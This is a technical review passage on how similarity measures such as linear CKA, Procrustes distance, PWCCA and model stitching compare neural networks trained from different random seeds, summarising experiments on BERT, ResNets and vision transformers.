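### Seeds and deleted components in BERT

Ding and colleagues proposed that a similarity measure should have specificity, meaning that it doesn't respond to changes that leave a network's behaviour the same, and sensitivity, meaning that it responds to changes that affect behaviour. They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of one network's activity.

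To test specificity, they compared pairs of BERT models trained from different seeds, measuring the distance from every layer of one model to every layer of both and averaging over five pairs. If the seed matters little, layer 7 of one model should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own model. Under PWCCA, it was closer to every layer of its own model than to the other model's layer 7. Under linear CKA, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance fell between the two and distinguished layers that were at least four or five apart.

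The sensitivity test used the deletion of BERT's smallest principal components described earlier. For each measure, it recorded how many components had to be deleted before the reduced layer was further from the original than two networks trained from different seeds are from each other, and how accurately the classifier could still judge sentiment at that point. Accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing gives 50%.

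| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeds the difference between seeds | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Linear CKA does worst here, even though it rates different seeds as close together and so has a low bar to clear. It does worst because it gives the most weight to directions with large singular values. Suppose a layer has one direction with a singular value of 10 and fifty with a singular value of 1, which together hold a third of the variance. Linear CKA squares the singular values before multiplying them, so deleting all fifty directions lowers the score only from 1 to 0.998. The squared Procrustes distance uses the singular values without squaring them, and it rises from 0 to 0.37 on a scale of 0 to 2.

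Both tests depend on assumptions about part of the question. In the first, any sensitivity to the seed counts as a fault, which is right only if seeds don't matter. Ding and colleagues therefore judged similarity measures against measured behaviour instead of intuition. From a collection of representations, they picked the one with the highest accuracy on some test as a reference. For each of the others, they computed its distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy. The rank correlation between the two should be high for a measure that tracks behaviour.

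| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT seed and layer | Classifier trained on the layer, question answering (QNLI) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT seed and layer | The same, sentiment (SST-2) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT seed and deleted components | The same, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed only | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
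| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14 seed and layer | Classifier trained on the layer, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14 seed and layer | The same, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14 seed only | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

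(The numbers are Spearman rank correlations. PWCCA has no scores for the image networks because their layers had more units than there were images.)

The high numbers in the first two rows are weak evidence about seeds. Accuracy there changes a lot with depth and only slightly with the seed, so a measure can do well just by distinguishing shallow layers from deep ones. Only the rows where just the seeds varied test whether a measure detects differences between seeds, and in most of them no measure does much better than chance.

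The exception is the HANS test, whose 100 models all started from one pretrained BERT and learned, with different fine-tuning seeds, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs where the second sentence shares words with the first but doesn't follow from it. All three measures partly tracked these differences, even though they used only activity on ordinary sentences. In most layers, PWCCA did significantly better than Procrustes distance, and Procrustes better than linear CKA.

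Some of the variation between seeds that CKA gives little weight to is therefore associated with a real difference in behaviour. Those directions may still not matter to the trained task, because the models behaved almost alike on the sentences they were trained for. Ding and colleagues suggest that HANS may be the exception because accuracy varied much more there than in the other seed tests. The method also reduces behaviour to a single accuracy score, although two networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

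### When a few images decide the score

In the BERT tests, linear CKA missed differences in small components. It can also show a large difference that comes from a handful of inputs. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studies image classifiers that are very deep or wide for the amount of training data. In these networks, linear CKA shows long runs of nearly identical consecutive layers. The layers in a run have almost the same first principal component, which explains most of the variance. But that component is quite different in a network trained from another seed.

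The cause was a small group of similar-looking images whose values on the first component were orders of magnitude above the median. In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, these images had blue backgrounds, while in a network that differed only in its seed, they had white ones. Plain blue images, made by copying one pixel across the whole picture, activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs they came from, but plain white images did not. The second network showed the reverse.

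When one component holds nearly all the variance in both networks, linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation between their first components. For these two networks, it would mostly measure whether they react strongly to the same background colour.

A small fraction of the images can bring linear CKA close to 0, even when two networks agree on all the others. Suppose networks F and G represent all images identically along one direction, with variance 1. Along a second direction, F's activity is 30 for 1% of the images and 0 for the rest, and G's is 30 for a different 1% and 0 for the rest. The second direction then holds 90% of the variance in each network, and linear CKA between them is about 0.01. If we leave out those 2% of the images, CKA is 1.

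When Nguyen and colleagues excluded the 10% of images with the largest values, the runs of similar layers disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one network, excluding 1% was enough. The first component's share of the variance also fell substantially. This test compared layers within a network. Leaving out the same images when comparing networks trained from different seeds would stop the background colours from affecting the score, but the score could then rise or fall, depending on how well the rest of the activity matches.

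Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that prevents the dominant component, without reducing accuracy on new images. The task therefore doesn't require such a component, though a network that already has one might still depend on it. Two other changes to training, starting from a pretrained network and using a form of regularisation called Shake-Shake, weakened the block structure and made representations more consistent between runs. This is some of the better evidence that disagreement between seeds can lie in high-variance directions the task doesn't need. It applies to networks that are large for their training data, since smaller ones trained on CIFAR-10 showed no such blocks.

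### Easy features take up more variance

Even among directions that a network does use, variance can be a poor guide to how much the task depends on each one. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to report two features of a string of bits, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly and read both out of its last hidden layer by linear classification, yet the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one about 5%.

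Linear CKA multiplies the variances from the two networks, so a tenfold gap in variance becomes a hundredfold gap in weight. On these two features alone, a second network without the hard one would still score 0.995 against the first, although it could do only half the task.

Comparisons of RSMs were misleading, as this predicts. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look very similar even to each other. In a version with several features of each kind, networks trained on hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks that computed easy features from the same input bits.

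Part of the reason is that networks learn simple features first, and the features they learn first end up with more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Making a feature more common in the data, so that the network learns it sooner, has a similar effect to making it easier.

Two networks can compute the same nonlinear feature using hidden layers that no linear map connects. For example, XOR is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. One network might compute it by adding a hidden unit for "only the first bit" to one for "only the second bit". Another might subtract a unit for "both bits" from a unit for "at least one bit". The first network's hidden layer is the same for 00 and 11, and the second's is the same for 01 and 10, so neither layer determines the other. If all four inputs are equally common, linear CKA between the two layers is 0.2 and CCA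 is 0.5.

In both networks, the readout needs only the direction that carries XOR. The other direction is task-irrelevant by the definition this reference uses for hidden layers, and removing it from both networks raises linear CKA to 1. But that direction is a by-product of how each network computes XOR, so removing it leaves only the answer they share and hides the difference in how they computed it.

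Lampinen and colleagues argue that switching to a measure that ignores variance does not solve the problem, because many components are just noise. Their two-feature network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to behaviour. They add that measures less obviously tied to variance, such as cosine similarity, gave similarly biased results.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for why trained networks so often look alike, even though representations can differ this much from the computations they serve. The systems may mostly be converging on the easiest features, which take up most of the variance everywhere whether or not they matter most. More optimistically, there may be real constraints on the solutions that systems learn, because only some are efficient to compute, satisfy the demands on behaviour, or can be reached by learning.

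Kapoor and colleagues found that networks are nearly as aligned after one pass through the data as at the end of training. This fits the first explanation well but doesn't exclude the second, since early learning is itself one of the constraints. Distinguishing the two would require comparing seeds on features that are hard to learn and known to be in use. In the networks discussed here, seeds agreed least on those features. These networks are small and their tasks artificial. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, but nobody has a list of the features a large network uses, so its similarity scores can't be checked against one.

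### Subtracting what the data and chance produce

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to training. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, pointed out that images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activity in the first layers of almost any network. They scrambled a trained ResNet-18 twice by adding large random numbers to its weights. On a sample of 20 images, linear CKA between the first layers of the two scrambled networks was 0.99, compared with 0.95 between the intact network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10.

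Their correction subtracts the similarity that the inputs already have. If $K$ is a layer's RSM and $K^0$ the same table computed from the raw inputs, they replace $K$ by

$$K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two tables entry by entry and sums. After a small repair that makes the result a valid table of dot products again, they compute CKA as usual. The two scrambled networks then scored 0.43 and the two trained ones 0.72. Between seeds, the corrected score still picked out corresponding layers.

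Cui and colleagues also repeated Ding and colleagues' corrupted-image test on 50 ResNet-18s trained from different seeds. The correction barely raised the average rank correlation between similarity and accuracy, from 0.139 to 0.145. It helped more in shallow layers than in deep ones, where the similarity of raw pixels explains less of the activity.

The correction doesn't separate relevant from irrelevant content either. It removes whatever networks share because of the inputs, and a task may need some of that. If the task were to reproduce the image, a perfect layer could have the same RSM as the inputs, and the correction would leave nothing to compare. The corrected score can still show that training, and not just the data, made two networks alike.

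A second kind of spurious similarity comes from having too few inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that even layers with no relation to each other have a positive expected score. Suppose each layer has $d$ uncorrelated units with variance 1, recorded on $n$ inputs. By chance, each of the $d^2$ covariances between the layers has an expected square of about $1/n$, so the numerator of linear CKA is about $d^2/n$. The same chance covariances appear within each layer, so the denominator is about $d+d^2/n$, and the score comes to roughly

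$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Two unrelated layers of 1,000 units each, with variance spread evenly across directions, would have a similarity score of about 0.5 when compared on 1,000 inputs. This inflation is smaller in real layers, where a few directions hold much of the variance, but it still grows with width. Many studies pick the best-matching pair of layers, which raises the score further, especially for deep networks because they have more pairs to choose from.

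To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its response to one image lines up with the other network's response to a different image. They do this 200 times or so and recompute the score each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

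Networks that differ only in their seed have the same width and depth, so this bias is equal for all pairs at a given layer and can't make one pair look more similar than another. It does raise the absolute score when there are few inputs. The chance score also rises with width, so the bias could contribute to the greater similarity that Kornblith and colleagues report between wider networks trained from different seeds.

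### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues used their calibration to test the claim that more capable models converge, which Huh and colleagues had based on comparisons between vision and language models. These models differ in design, data and modality, so the work is only indirect evidence about networks trained from different seeds. It is relevant to them mainly because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the similarity measure.

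Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model on 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For a similarity score based on Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But it stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours.

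*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues in reply that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper adds a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that joins every input. It then counts the links that two models' trees share.

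After calibration, tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the corresponding distance differed between the models. When a 10% mismatch cut the weight to about 0.4, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. With a tolerance ten times stricter, each kept about 6%, and the rise with model size flattened. They concluded that the main divide is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure.

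Shi, Han and colleagues dispute both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They prove that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats a local measure. There were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but the paper did not establish a trend with size.

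They also question whether calibration really removed the global trend. The chance level of a maximum over many layers grows with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so subtracting it lowers some models' scores more than others. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. At a fixed layer, either halfway through or at the end, calibration did not change the trend's sign. If they are right, whether the models converge globally is still an open question.

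This exchange doesn't settle whether models agree on the task-relevant part of a layer. Distances between inputs depend mostly on high-variance directions, and so do nearest neighbours and spanning trees. In network B, an input's neighbours are mostly inputs with a similar $x_2$, which the network never uses. Two models could therefore agree on every neighbour because of shared content that neither needs.

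### What activity alone can show

Better weighting or calibration can't make a similarity score computed from hidden activity alone track the directions the task uses. Suppose two networks have the same hidden activity, $(x_1,\,3x_2)$, but one outputs $x_1$ and the other outputs $x_2$. The direction that is relevant in the first is irrelevant in the second. Any such score must rate the networks as identical, because they differ only in their readouts.

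If CCA is 1 and both layers have the same number of directions, any linear readout from one layer has an exact counterpart on the other, so the networks share whatever content the task uses. Real scores fall short of 1, and then it matters which directions the networks don't share. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated directions with variances 4 and 1, and another layer has only the first. Linear CKA between them is 0.97, the same as Nanda and colleagues found for two ResNet18s trained from different seeds. So a pair of networks can score that high even if one lacks a direction that holds a fifth of the other's variance, and the task might depend on that direction.

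Low scores are inconclusive too. *Contravariance Theory* proves that linear CKA can come arbitrarily close to zero for networks that compute the same function and match exactly in the core they need for it. In the earlier pair with activities $(10x_1,\,x_2)$ and $(x_1,\,10x_2)$, replacing the 10 with ever larger numbers drives the score toward zero, though $x_1$ and $x_2$ can still be read perfectly from both networks. Superposition or a few unusual images can also lower the score. To learn whether a difference between two layers matters, one has to run the layers that come after them.

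## Does a successful stitch show that two networks represent the same thing?

Stitching runs the later layers of one network on activity from another. The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the later layers is the receiver. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Train two networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Cut both after the same layer. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
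3. Join the two halves with a small new layer, the stitch.
4. Train the stitch alone, usually on the task that both networks learned.
5. Compare the joined network's test performance with the receiver's own.

The difference is the stitching penalty. If $f_{\le\ell}$ stands for the sender's first $\ell$ layers, $g_{>\ell}$ for the receiver's layers after the cut, $\mathcal L$ for the loss and $\mathcal S$ for the set of maps the stitch may use, then

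$$\text{penalty}=\min_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(g_{>\ell}\circ s\circ f_{\le\ell})-\mathcal L(g).$$

The permitted maps are usually affine, meaning they multiply by a matrix and add a constant. In a convolutional network, the stitch is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every image position. It can recombine channels but can't move information between positions.

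The restriction matters because a powerful enough stitch could learn the task by itself. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked for this by using an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at deeper cuts. When they also trained the receiver's layers, they could no longer tell from the result whether the sender had been trained.

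### Only the receiver's needs count

Stitching seems well suited to networks that differ in task-irrelevant directions, because the penalty depends only on what the receiver's later layers do with the activity. Networks A, B and C from the first example all stitch into one another with no penalty, even though linear CKA between A and B is 0.11. Bansal and colleagues give a similar case, in which they add 1,000 unused random coordinates to a representation. If the original has 64 uncorrelated units and all coordinates have equal variance, linear CKA between the two versions is only $\sqrt{64/1064}\approx0.25$, but a stitch can ignore the new coordinates by giving them a weight of zero.

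The penalty is also easier to interpret than a CKA score such as 0.8. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that the receiver loses that much accuracy when its input comes from the sender's layers. The penalty can differ between the two directions, so one network's layer can replace another's without the reverse being true.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), where they asked whether the differences between retrained networks are "genuine or just apparent". They noted that if the sender's representation is invertible, some map to the receiver's representation always exists, since one could recover the image and run the receiver on it. A successful stitch is therefore evidence of similarity only if the map is simple.

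### Penalties between seeds

Bansal and colleagues contrasted two extremes: a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every training run produces different and incompatible internals, and an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks are roughly alike inside. The team trained pairs of networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, using ResNets of several widths and depths, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. They could stitch every pair at every layer they tried, and the error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave similar results.

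Linear CKA between such pairs varied widely and could be close to 0. One of the designs was ResNet-164, in which Nguyen and colleagues had found dominant components that depend on the seed. If these networks also had such components, the low penalties mean that the receiver could work even if the sender didn't share them, or that the stitch could rebuild whatever the receiver needed.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). They stitched pairs of ResNet-20s and of ten-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and pairs of Inception V1 networks trained to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces. Most stitched ResNet-20s were nearly as accurate as the receiver. The worst result came from cutting a ResNet-20 after its first convolutional layer, which still gave 80% of the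 receiver's accuracy. Stitching worked better with wider networks.

They also limited how many dimensions the stitch could pass on, and found that the size of a principal component poorly predicted how much useful information it carried. This agrees with the doubts about variance raised in the previous section.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, bound the stitching penalty using kernel alignment, the family of scores to which linear CKA belongs. The bound requires the receiver's later layers to be Lipschitz, meaning that their output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in activity. High alignment therefore limits the penalty, but the penalty can also be low when alignment is low, as the random coordinates show.

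Much of the compatibility between networks, at least in their early layers, seems to come from the images rather than the task. Bansal and colleagues trained some networks only to tell animals from objects, and others with up to half of the labels randomised. When stitched into an ordinary ten-class network, the first half of these networks' layers worked as well as the layers they replaced. This failed only when every label was random.

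### Two ways to train the stitch

Bansal and colleagues trained the stitch on the task, which is called task-loss matching. The alternative, direct matching, does not use the task during training. It fits a regression from one layer to the other, so that the stitched activity resembles what the receiver's own early layers would have produced. Researchers then test whether the receiver still works.

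With a single linear readout after the cut, the choice makes little difference. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the sender's and receiver's activity, and $W$ the receiver's readout. Least squares gives the stitch $X^{+}Y$, so the stitched output is

$$XX^{+}YW.$$

The matrix $XX^{+}$ projects onto everything a linear map can obtain from $X$, so no linear stitch could bring the stitched network's output closer in squared error to the receiver's own output, $YW$. This holds no matter how much of $Y$ the sender can't reproduce. For example, networks D and E share $s$ but not $p$ or $q$. Direct matching feeds $(s,s)$ into E in place of $(s+q,\,s-q)$, and E still outputs $s$.

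Nonlinear layers break this equivalence. If some of the receiver's usual activity is missing, later units may fall on the wrong side of their thresholds, even when the task doesn't need the missing content. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching worked fairly well at many layers but made accuracy collapse at several others, where task-loss matching succeeded. At those layers the sender had the necessary information, but direct matching didn't present it in a form the receiver could handle.

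Task-loss matching looks like the fairer test because it gives no weight to surplus activity, but it doesn't require the stitch to produce activity that the receiver would have in normal use.

### Late layers in early positions

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, extended the method to layers at different depths. They trained all 16 ResNets with one or two blocks in each of four stages to over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then stitched every layer of every network into every layer of every other. They expected high accuracy only when the two stitched layers were at about the same relative depth.

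A sender's layer worked well in almost any receiver position at the same relative depth or earlier. Activity from near the end of the sender could replace activity near the start of the receiver, whose remaining layers then processed it again. Early layers did not work in late positions. The same pattern appeared between a ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34.

Hernandez and colleagues considered that the stitch might only have to pass on the image's class, which late layers still contain, or that it might learn to "hack" the receiver by producing unusual activity that happens to trigger the right answer. They found that the stitched activity was usually further from the receiver's normal activity at that point than the output of a stitch trained by direct matching, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

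Balogh and Jelasity (2024) provided stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, then repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test, which checks whether a layer in one network is most similar to the corresponding layer in another. They also ran an easier version within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself.

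| Measure | ResNet-18, different seeds | Transformer, different seeds | ResNet-18, same network | Transformer, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 96% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct matching, judged by remaining distance | 93% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 66% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Task-loss matching, judged by accuracy | 35% | 10% | 64% | 24% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

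Under task-loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. This must be partly because most of the stitched networks were almost as accurate as the receiver, so tiny differences in accuracy determined which layer ranked as most similar. The small differences make the test harsh, but they also mean that accuracy after task-loss matching can barely distinguish one layer from another.

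Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise activity unlike that layer's normal activity. In most cases, the detectors could almost perfectly distinguish normal activity from the activity produced by stitches trained on the task loss. This was true even for some stitches that joined a layer to itself and began training as the identity map, which was already a perfect solution. Activity stayed closest to normal when the stitch joined an early layer to itself or to its counterpart in another network. Direct matching produced normal-looking activity whenever it reached high accuracy.

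Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching for this reason. In their version of Ding and colleagues' deletion tests, the accuracy of direct matching tracked how well a linear classifier could use the layer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for linear CKA. But direct matching is less suitable when the question is about task-irrelevant directions, because it fits the receiver's normal activity, including the parts that are specific to that network and irrelevant to the task.

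### Colours, birdsong and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built pairs of networks that they knew relied on different information. They gave each handwritten digit a coloured background, so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. They trained one network on images with random colours, where only the shape predicted the label, and another on images with random shapes, where only the colour predicted it.

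When the stitch was trained on images where colour and shape agreed, the colour network could be stitched into the shape network at every layer, and the result was more accurate than the shape network alone. A third network, trained only on plain patches of colour, also worked.

The colour networks might have passed along shape information that they didn't use. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images used for stitching, so that the sender had no shapes to pass on, and used a receiver trained only on greyscale digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer.

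They went on to replace the sender altogether with ten random vectors, one for each class, plus some noise around each. This also worked at every layer of the digit network. With larger ResNet-50s, success depended on depth:

| Activity stitched into the receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final readout | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ImageNet, into a birdsong network | 15% | 19% | 25% | 46% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
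| Clustered noise, into an ImageNet network | 5% | 4% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |

(Each column gives the accuracy when the stitch comes just before that part of the receiver. The first row uses photographs from ten ImageNet classes.)

Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches succeed because the activity forms well-separated clusters. The geometry is simple. Suppose a layer gathers the images of each of $K$ classes tightly around a centre $c_k$, and no centre is an affine combination of the others. For each class, choose any activity $t_k$ that the receiver assigns to that class. An affine map can send every $c_k$ to its $t_k$ at once, and the joined network will then classify almost every image correctly. It makes no difference what separated the classes in the first place. (A convolutional stitch has less freedom, because it must use the same map at every position.)

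By the same argument, a stitch should be able to send $c_k$ to $t_{k+1}$ instead. Smith and colleagues tested this by stitching a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that images of 7 counted as 8. The stitch worked, especially in the later layers. When they increased the noise around the random vectors until the clusters overlapped, accuracy dropped.

In many of these experiments, the stitch learns a different task from the receiver's, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge is a departure from how Bansal and colleagues used stitching. The experiments show that we can't infer from a low penalty that two networks use the same cues, especially in late layers, where classifiers tend to cluster images by class anyway. But they don't show that networks trained from different seeds use different cues.

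A successful stitch in the middle of a network is harder to dismiss. The sender has not yet separated the classes there, and an affine map can't complete the separation, so the receiver's later layers must be able to continue from the sender's partly processed images. Those layers do more than supply generic nonlinear functions. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced either the sender or the receiver with a random network, accuracy was low except where the random part was only a few layers deep. Successful mid-network stitches between seeds are therefore evidence of compatible processing, though the late-into-early results show that compatible layers need not correspond.

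### What a low penalty proves

A penalty near zero shows that the sender's layer contains the information the receiver's later layers need for the task, and that the permitted map can extract it on data like the test data. The sender may not use this information itself. For example, a stitch could connect network B without penalty to a network that outputs $x_2$, because the stitch can extract $x_2$ from the direction that B's own readout does not use.

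Stitching therefore sets aside the receiver's task-irrelevant directions but not the sender's. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) criticises stitching for this, and also because a stitch can succeed by producing only a few sufficient patterns of activity while ignoring the receiver's natural variation. His alternative learns a rotation for each network that separates the directions affecting its behaviour from the rest. It then replaces the behaviour-relevant part of one network's activity with the matching part from another network, or from the same network on another input, and checks whether the output changes as it should. For instance, if a network has to repeat a symbol as many times as it counted, transplanting a count of 5 should make it produce five symbols.

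This test is stricter than an ordinary stitch because the swaps have to work in both directions. Grant used it to show that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task they learned. He trained only two seeds for each version of the task, so the work is more useful as a method for comparing seeds than as evidence about them.

A high penalty is also ambiguous, because training can miss a good map. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are not similar, since the stitch has failed even though it could have succeeded without matching the representations. But Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results by starting from the direct-matching solution, and Smith and colleagues suspect that some of their failures came from too little training.

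Even a perfectly trained affine stitch can fail between networks with the same features. In the superposition example, two networks each stored the same four features in two units but paired them differently, so no affine map from one layer to the other recovers all four. When a stitch fails, the sender may still have the information the receiver needed, in a form the permitted map couldn't extract.

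### Testing what the networks ignore

Ordinary stitching can't detect the difference between the colour and shape networks. Let $c$ be the colour and $d$ the digit's shape, each coded as a number, and suppose $c=d$ in every image used for stitching. One network has the hidden unit $c$ and the other has $d$, so a stitch that copies the unit unchanged has no penalty. The networks differ only on inputs with $c\ne d$, which never occur among these images, so their whole difference lies in a null direction of the input.

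Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a version of the test that includes such inputs. They call two networks forward compatible if the receiver can perform its task using the sender's activity, which is what ordinary stitching measures. The networks are backward compatible if images that the sender represents identically also have similar representations in the receiver. Nanda and colleagues' measure of shared invariances tests backward compatibility without stitching.

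To test both at once, Athanasiadis and colleagues use Nanda and colleagues' method to turn random noise into a counterpart for each training image, one that the sender represents almost identically at the cut. They train the stitch on these generated images, using the receiver's own outputs for them as targets, and then test it on real images. Because the sender's representations of a generated image and its original nearly match, the joined network must give both nearly the same output. If the receiver on its own also gives both nearly the same output, the stitch learns what it would have learned from real images. If it doesn't, training on those targets gives the stitch the wrong map.

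In the example, inputs that the colour network represents identically have the same $c$ but can have any $d$. The receiver's outputs depend on $d$, which the stitch can't predict from $c$, so the stitch fails.

The experiments used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and scored how well the joined network's predicted probabilities agreed with the receiver's. The receiver was always the same, and four senders differed from it to an increasing degree:

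| Sender | Ordinary stitching | Invariance-aware stitching |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver itself | High agreement in deep layers | Smallest fall with depth |
| Same training, different seed | High agreement in deep layers | Larger fall |
| Self-supervised training on the same images | High agreement in deep layers | Larger still |
| Trained on images with coloured pixels that reveal the class | High agreement in deep layers | Falls quickly to chance |

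The last sender had learned to rely on the added pixels and did little better than guessing on images without them. Ordinary stitching still rated it as compatible with a network that had never needed those pixels. Direct matching gave the same result, so training the stitch on the task isn't the only cause.

A related experiment tested whether the stitch can learn to use a cue that neither network has learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 network, using images with pixels that revealed the class. These pixels were new to both networks. Ordinary stitches used them, while invariance-aware ones mostly did not. Even an affine stitch can evidently do some learning itself, despite the reassuring results with random senders.

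One control used the generated images but trained the stitch on the original class labels instead of the receiver's outputs. Its results were close to those of ordinary stitching. So the images preserved what the sender needed, and the lower scores came from how the receiver responded to them.

With the remedy, networks trained from two different seeds appear to agree partially rather than almost completely. Networks trained adversarially from different seeds agreed more than ordinary ones, as Nanda and colleagues had also found. How much the lower scores matter depends on whether one cares about inputs outside the training data. The generated images begin as noise, and the receiver may respond erratically to them even if it relies on the same cues in real photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues concede that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for deciding between the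 two conclusions. They also tested only image classifiers.

But differences of this kind can matter in practice. A stitch trained and tested on ordinary sentence pairs could easily have a low penalty between two of Ding and colleagues' fine-tuned BERTs, because the data would not include the misleading HANS pairs on which the two models perform differently.

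## What the seed-specific directions contain, and whether they affect behaviour

Ding and colleagues' fine-tuned BERTs behaved alike on ordinary sentences but differently on misleading ones, so whether a direction is irrelevant depends on the inputs. For example, suppose that two cues, $c$ and $d$, always agree in the training data, and that three networks all have the hidden activity $(c,d)$. One outputs $c$, one outputs $d$, and one outputs $(c+d)/2$. They give the same output on every training example, but on an input with $c=1$ and $d=-1$, their outputs are 1, −1 and 0.

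The part of a representation that varies between seeds may be irrelevant on the training examples but matter on new examples of the same kind, or it may matter only on unfamiliar inputs. Showing that it is irrelevant therefore takes separate evidence for each of these three kinds of input.

### How images are arranged within a category

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, studied what varies between seeds in image classifiers. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a network with nine convolutional layers, on the same CIFAR-10 images in the same order, varying only the initial weights. The copies' accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%.

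Mehrer and colleagues recorded each layer's responses to 1,000 test images, 100 from each category. They measured the distance between every pair of responses as one minus their correlation, which gave 499,500 distances per layer. Their consistency score is the squared correlation between two networks' distances, averaged over all 45 pairs of networks.

In All-CNN-C, consistency was high in the first layer and fell to 44% in the last. In a second design it fell to 71%. In ten AlexNets trained on ImageNet, it was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and rose to 84% in the layer before the output. The drop in All-CNN-C was about as large as the drop between networks trained on entirely separate photographs of the same categories. Part of the All-CNN-C drop came from the choice of distance, since consistency in the last layer was 74% with Euclidean distances, but it fell with depth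 under every distance tested.

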